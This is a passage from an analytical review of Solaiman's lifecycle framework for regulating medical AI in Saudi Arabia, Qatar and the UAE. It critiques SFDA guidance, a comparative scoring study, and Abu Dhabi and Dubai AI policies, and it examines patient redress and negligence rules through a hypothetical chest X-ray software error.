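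The SFDA expects in its guidance that AI devices will often have a "novel clinical association", in which case the manufacturer may have to produce new evidence, perhaps from a clinical trial. Solaiman doubts that novelty is so common, because a third of the American devices had non-AI predicates and some of them mainly added automation. This is weak evidence, since he also reports concerns that the FDA interprets equivalence too loosely, and a lenient clearance does not show that a device's clinical basis was well established. But he is right that the SFDA needs clearer criteria, because it lists a "novel algorithm" as one possible reason for finding novelty, which could cover almost any new AI product.

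His most serious criticism is of the rules on adaptive algorithms. MDS-G010 requires procedures for evaluating changes but does not explain what counts as a change when software adjusts itself. If a model updates every night, the manufacturer might have to send a notice every day, or might decide that no single update was significant and never report the total effect. The risk plan's triggers for updates help a little, but the American system of agreeing planned changes in advance would give the manufacturer and the regulator a clearer limit.

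MDS-G027 resolves none of these problems. It doesn't define "end users", contains no test of novelty, and covers algorithm changes in one sentence that again calls for procedures. The SFDA's website still dates MDS-G010 to January 2023, so there is no sign of an improved version.

### How Saudi Arabia compares

*From principles to binding rules* (Alqheedan, 2026) compares Saudi governance of medical AI with that of the EU, the United States and China. It draws on 19 documents, two of which are international benchmarks, and scores each jurisdiction from 0 to 2 on ten dimensions, where 1 means partial or non-binding rules and 2 means codified or binding ones. The EU received 16 out of 20, Saudi Arabia 15, the United States 14 and China 6.

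Alqheedan was the only coder. When he rescored 12 of the 40 results without seeing his earlier scores, 10 matched. He later cut the Saudi score for independent auditing from 2 to 1, which broke a tie with the EU. When he weighted the dimensions at random 1,000 times, the full ranking stayed the same in only 53.5% of trials.

Alqheedan's treatment of guidance is a bigger problem. He gives guidance a score of 1, but raises it to 2 if the guidance serves as a "compliance benchmark", and he places MDS-G010 in the higher category. Saudi Arabia therefore scores 2 for the legal status of its rules, although he states that it had no binding health law specific to AI by mid-2026. If its five top scores (legal status, risk classification, health-specific rules, transparency and post-market monitoring) drop to 1 because guidance is not binding, its total falls from 15 to 10. Alqheedan does not report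 this lower total, which is recalculated from his published scores.

The American total would also fall, because much of it rests on FDA guidance that is formally non-binding. If the scores for risk classification, health-specific rules and post-market monitoring each lost a point, it would be about 11. The EU would stay at 16, so Saudi Arabia would be six points behind it instead of one. A Saudi total of 10 is probably too low, since the device law gives parts of MDS-G010 real force, but the drop from 15 to 10 shows how much the score depends on Solaiman's unresolved question.

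Alqheedan may also have been too strict about auditing. He gave Saudi Arabia a score of 1 because MDS-G010 describes audits within a company's own quality system, whereas the EU requires checks by outside bodies. But the SFDA reviews applications itself, and Alghuraibi mentions updated guidance on SFDA inspections and audits of manufacturers. The nine Saudi documents Alqheedan examined include neither the rules on these inspections nor MDS-REQ 1.

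Alqheedan did include a draft Responsible AI Policy, which Saudi Arabia opened to public consultation in early 2026. He knew it only from secondary reports and capped any score based on it at 1. He proposes adding binding rules on sharing health data between systems, either to this policy or to the country's data protection law. He would also add some of Saudi Arabia's voluntary AI ethics principles, as well as liability and redress for patients harmed by AI, to the SFDA's approval criteria. MDS-G010, Solaiman's model for the approval stage, does not mention informed consent or compensation, and he criticises the FDA for the same omissions.

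## Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's rules for AI in use, and how the three stages would connect

The Saudi rules govern manufacturers and largely leave out the hospitals that use their products. For hospital use, the last stage of the TLA, Solaiman turns to the UAE, where Abu Dhabi and Dubai each have their own health regulator and policies on AI. Both regulators can inspect hospitals and impose sanctions on them.

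### The two policies

The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Sector* (2018) applies to licensed hospitals and clinics, health insurers, licensed medical researchers and drug manufacturers based in the UAE. It also applies to any "end-user" based in the country that uses Abu Dhabi patients' data in AI work. Solaiman takes this to include AI developers, but the policy defines an end-user as someone within the health sector, so a software company without a health licence might dispute his reading.

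The policy treats AI as "supportive technology", which means a human makes the final decision and is responsible for what the technology does. Hospitals must make clear at what point AI enters a patient's care and where the doctor's role begins and ends. They must also audit the software regularly, teach staff and patients about it, and report any known or suspected incident to the department. If the software develops a fault, it must alert its users and shut down gradually.

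The software and each major upgrade to it need certification from "recognized international agencies". The department does not name any agencies or define a major upgrade, which leaves much the same gap for adaptive algorithms as MDS-G010 does.

The Dubai Health Authority (DHA) launched its policy in August 2021. It covers much the same groups as Abu Dhabi's but is more detailed, and Solaiman uses it as his main example. It requires AI to be free of bias and to respect patients' autonomy. Those responsible for a system must disclose which data sets they used, how the system fits into care and what part the health professional plays in the final decision. The designer, developer, operator and end users must agree who is accountable for its outputs. Users must report incidents to the DHA, and the system must give them a way to appeal against significant decisions. Solaiman treats these appeals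 as a form of redress for patients, but the users of diagnostic software are more often doctors.

He also writes that "the UAE policies" require AI to be free of bias and to comply with medical liability law. This is true of Dubai's policy, but Abu Dhabi's has no clause on bias, liability law or appeals.

### Penalties and current versions

Solaiman regards both policies as binding because they impose duties and provide for penalties. Mukherjee and Alase (2026), two lawyers who practise in this field, likewise write in *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?* that the policies "effectively function as binding regulations". In Diplomatic Courier, Solaiman wrote more cautiously of "binding elements", which fits the Abu Dhabi text better. That policy states that everyone it covers must comply, but some of its provisions only describe what the department "expects" of AI tools or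 plans to set up later.

The Abu Dhabi policy specifies no fines but refers to a chapter on sanctions in the department's manual for regulators. The department has much more power over hospitals, which it licenses, than over developers that need no licence. UAE federal law is more specific about the misuse of data. According to Mukherjee and Alase, anyone who uses or discloses medical records without authority faces at least six months in prison and a fine of 20,000 to 100,000 dirhams (about $5,400 to $27,000). These penalties would not help a patient whom the software had misdiagnosed. Neither they nor Solaiman describes a case in which a regulator penalised anyone under the AI policies, so it is unclear how readily the regulators use their powers.

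It is also unclear whether Abu Dhabi's 2018 text is still current. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Policies* page listed it under its original title in September 2026, but a later document from the department cites an AI policy dated June 2025. Mukherjee and Alase treated the 2018 and 2021 policies as current in May 2026. A national policy may follow. The UAE Ministry of Health and Prevention's *MoHAP organizes workshop on development of National Policy* (2026) reports that work on one was under way in February.

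### Abu Dhabi's Responsible AI Standard

The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (October 2025) is far more detailed than either policy. It applies to the department and to every licensed health organisation that develops, buys or uses AI. It covers administrative and financial software as well as clinical tools, so it would apply to the kind of hospital booking system that falls outside Saudi device approval.

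A hospital must assess the risk of each AI system, add safeguards and then rate the risk that remains. If that risk is very high, the hospital may not use the system. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before and after the hospital starts using it, to check it against ethical and legal requirements. The hospital conducts this assessment in coordination with the department. Medium-risk systems are subject to reporting duties, while low-risk systems need only monitoring. Since hospitals classify their own systems, they have an incentive to rate them low, so much depends on how closely the department audits them.

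A person must oversee all AI, either by approving each output or by supervising the system and stepping in when necessary. Hospitals must tell patients when AI contributes to a decision about their care, and explain its purpose and limits in plain language. They must also tell patients about their right to opt out of AI services "where applicable", but the standard does not define when that is. The standard also fills the 2018 policy's gap on bias by requiring data that reflects the age, gender, ethnicity and social background of the patients the system is for.

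The computers that run the AI and store its data, including those at backup sites, must be in the UAE. Developers and support staff should connect to them remotely only from within the country. Federal law already restricts sending health data abroad but allows exceptions, whereas this clause lists none. A foreign manufacturer would therefore need engineers in the UAE to repair its software.

Hospitals would struggle to follow some of the rules literally. Data sets must have no missing values, although hospital records nearly always have some. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health also forbids training a model on "production data", which normally means data from live use, but the same standard requires feedback from real-world outcomes to refine models. Read strictly, the ban would rule out an adaptive algorithm that learned from a hospital's own patients.

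Hospitals must report regularly on their compliance, and the department also audits them. For any breach, it "may impose sanctions" under the disciplinary regulations for Abu Dhabi's health sector, but the standard again gives no amounts. The department was due to revise the standard in October 2026, but no second version seems to have appeared. That month it published a separate framework for AI that performs clinical work, according to Emirates 24|7's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (2026).

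### An AI bill of rights

Neither the 2018 policy nor the 2025 standard entitles an injured patient to compensation, and Solaiman mentions no such right in Dubai's policy. He proposes an AI bill of rights to connect these rules to the patient. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE already have charters of patients' rights, as do Britain and the United States, and he would add AI provisions to them. Patients would have rights concerning consent, transparency and the use of their data, and could ask why AI was involved in their care. They could opt out where a suitable human alternative existed. They would also have a simple way to seek redress, such as complaining to a hospital AI committee, which could resolve the matter or refer it to an ethics body or the legal system.

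For appeals, Solaiman points to a proposal by Glenn Cohen (his co-editor on the *Research Handbook*) and colleagues. Human experts would review a disputed decision, such as a doubtful diagnosis or a choice to treat one patient before another, and could consider facts that the software had not taken into account.

Abu Dhabi's standard already provides for notice, explanation and opting out, but mostly as duties that hospitals owe to their regulator. A bill of rights could let patients enforce these duties directly, depending on the legal force of each country's charter, which Solaiman does not examine.

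Redress is the least developed part of Solaiman's proposal. A hospital committee would be judging software that its own hospital had chosen, and he doesn't explain who would compensate a patient whose complaint succeeded. The right to opt out could also weaken as AI spreads, because a hospital might no longer employ enough radiologists to read every scan without it. Requiring hospitals to keep a human alternative available could address this, but it would be expensive, and Solaiman does not propose it.

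### Negligence and the clinician's final decision

Solaiman gives two reasons for changing negligence law: employers may require doctors to use AI, and AI may set the standard of care. A doctor required to use a program did not choose it and may be unable to check it, so there is a good case for moving liability to the hospital or the manufacturer. But if AI set the standard of care, a doctor who disagreed with it would be at greater risk of a negligence claim.

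Suppose a program misses 4 out of 100 cancers, while radiologists working alone miss 10. A radiologist overrules the program's warning about a patient, who turns out to have cancer. If AI set the standard of care, her decision would look negligent because the program misses fewer cancers. But she may have relied on something in the patient's history that the program never received, and the averages do not show whether her reasons were good. Solaiman does not propose a test that courts could apply to such a case.

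Abu Dhabi has kept responsibility with the clinician. Its 2018 policy makes the human user responsible for the technology's actions, and under the 2025 standard clinicians "should retain ultimate decision-making authority" whenever AI assists in care. This gives patients an identifiable person to hold responsible. But it can be unfair to a doctor who has formal authority and little real choice, for instance because her hospital requires her to use the software and to justify every disagreement with it. The rule also leaves courts to decide what counts as negligence, which depends on how a careful doctor would have used that authority.

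Dubai's requirement to agree on accountability in advance is closer to what Solaiman wants. A hospital that required its doctors to use a program could accept liability for the program's errors or make the manufacturer accept it. But patients would not normally take part in these negotiations, and a large manufacturer might be able to push most of the risk onto a small clinic.

Abu Dhabi's new framework will make the question harder to avoid. It concerns systems that carry out clinical activities themselves, but Emirates 24|7 describes it as having physician accountability "at the core".

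### One tool in three countries

Solaiman argues that work at each stage of the TLA makes the next stage easier. In his example, a hospital AI system invents information and harms a patient, and the developer's research records then help the hospital report the error to the DHA. The invented case below fills in the steps.

A team in Doha builds software that compares a patient's chest X-ray with earlier ones and drafts a report for the doctor. It trains the software on 40,000 X-rays, of which only 1,200 (3%) come from the portable machines that hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The team completes the Qatari checklist and records this shortage, the software's intended use, and the accuracy it considers acceptable.

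It then applies to the SFDA, which expects evidence that the software works for its intended patients. The team already knows from the checklist that it has little evidence on portable machines, so it includes them in its study at Saudi hospitals. The software makes many more errors on images from these machines, and the team restricts the software's intended use to fixed machines. Solaiman expects such records to supply evidence for the SFDA's risk assessment, avoid duplicate work and reduce the chance of rejection.

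Later, a hospital in Dubai uses the software on a portable X-ray from its intensive care unit. The draft report describes a shadow on the lung as unchanged since the previous year, but the patient has never had an X-ray before. The doctor trusts the report, and the patient's tuberculosis goes untreated for six weeks. The hospital then discovers the error and reports it to the DHA. The developer's records show that the software was unreliable on portable images and that the hospital used it outside its intended purpose. The hospital can stop using the software in intensive care and recheck the other patients there.

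The records are useful, but they may not explain the whole error. A shortage of portable images could explain a poor reading of the shadow, but not the invention of an earlier X-ray. The team would have had to test the written reports separately. The patient also has no new way to claim compensation, but now has better evidence for an ordinary negligence claim.

This chain combines the rules of three countries, and no single country requires all of it. The hospital in Dubai could have bought software that nobody in Qatar or Saudi Arabia had examined. SFDA approval would not be enough to sell the software in the UAE. Mukherjee and Alase explain that medical software has to go through the UAE's own registration process, under a federal law that took effect in January 2025. Abu Dhabi's policy accepts certificates from "recognized international agencies" without specifying whether the SFDA is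 one. Qatar's certification scheme does not exist yet, so the other two countries have no Qatari certificates to recognise. Solaiman cites no rule under which any of the three countries accepts another's certificate or approval.

Part of his argument works without such a rule, because a developer can submit the same test results and records to several regulators, and each can reach its own decision. But this depends on the developer keeping good records and handing them over. Solaiman does not explain how the DHA would obtain these records from an uncooperative team in Doha, or how the SFDA would learn of an error in Dubai that might cast doubt on its own approval.

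### Red tape and centralised states

Solaiman himself raises several objections to the TLA, including that it might add red tape without making patients safer. Other lifecycle frameworks already include post-market monitoring, so manufacturers might have to document the same things twice for different bodies. Calvin Ho, a legal scholar whose work Solaiman discusses with approval, has warned that lifecycle governance in general can become too bureaucratic and intrude on research.

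Abu Dhabi's 2025 standard strengthens this objection because it covers AI "from inception and deployment to decommissioning". A hospital there that develops its own software already has one regulator and one set of requirements for the whole process. The standard does not entirely replace the TLA, since it binds only the department and the organisations it licenses, which may not include a foreign manufacturer. But it shows that one regulator can cover much of the lifecycle without borrowing rules from its neighbours.

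Solaiman also calls the TLA the first comprehensive proposal to cover the full lifecycle and center on health law and ethics, though parts of the idea are older. He reports that Gerke and colleagues argued in 2020 that regulators should look beyond the product to the system around it, including hospital workflows, liability and insurance. They suggested starting with smaller steps, such as studying how clinicians respond to AI and what training they need.

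He also raises the objection that the Gulf examples work partly because the three countries have compact health systems and strong central coordination. In Diplomatic Courier, he had presented centralised government as a reason the region could pioneer a global model. Centralisation may well help the Gulf states adopt the TLA, but it makes their experience a weaker guide for other countries. Solaiman accepts that the research stage would be hard to fit into the FDA's existing system, and that the TLA could add to the costs the EU's AI Act already imposes.

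His description suits Qatar better than Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Saudi Arabia has more than 30 million people. The UAE divides health regulation between federal and local bodies, so a company with hospitals in both Abu Dhabi and Dubai must already follow two AI policies.

Solaiman responds to both objections as he does to the shortage of experts, by saying that countries should adopt the TLA proportionately. A country that already had strong post-market monitoring would add only what was missing. This would limit the red tape but leave much less of the TLA. In the EU, for example, the main additions would probably be the rights to opt out, to appeal and to obtain redress, which legislators could create without adopting a three-stage framework.
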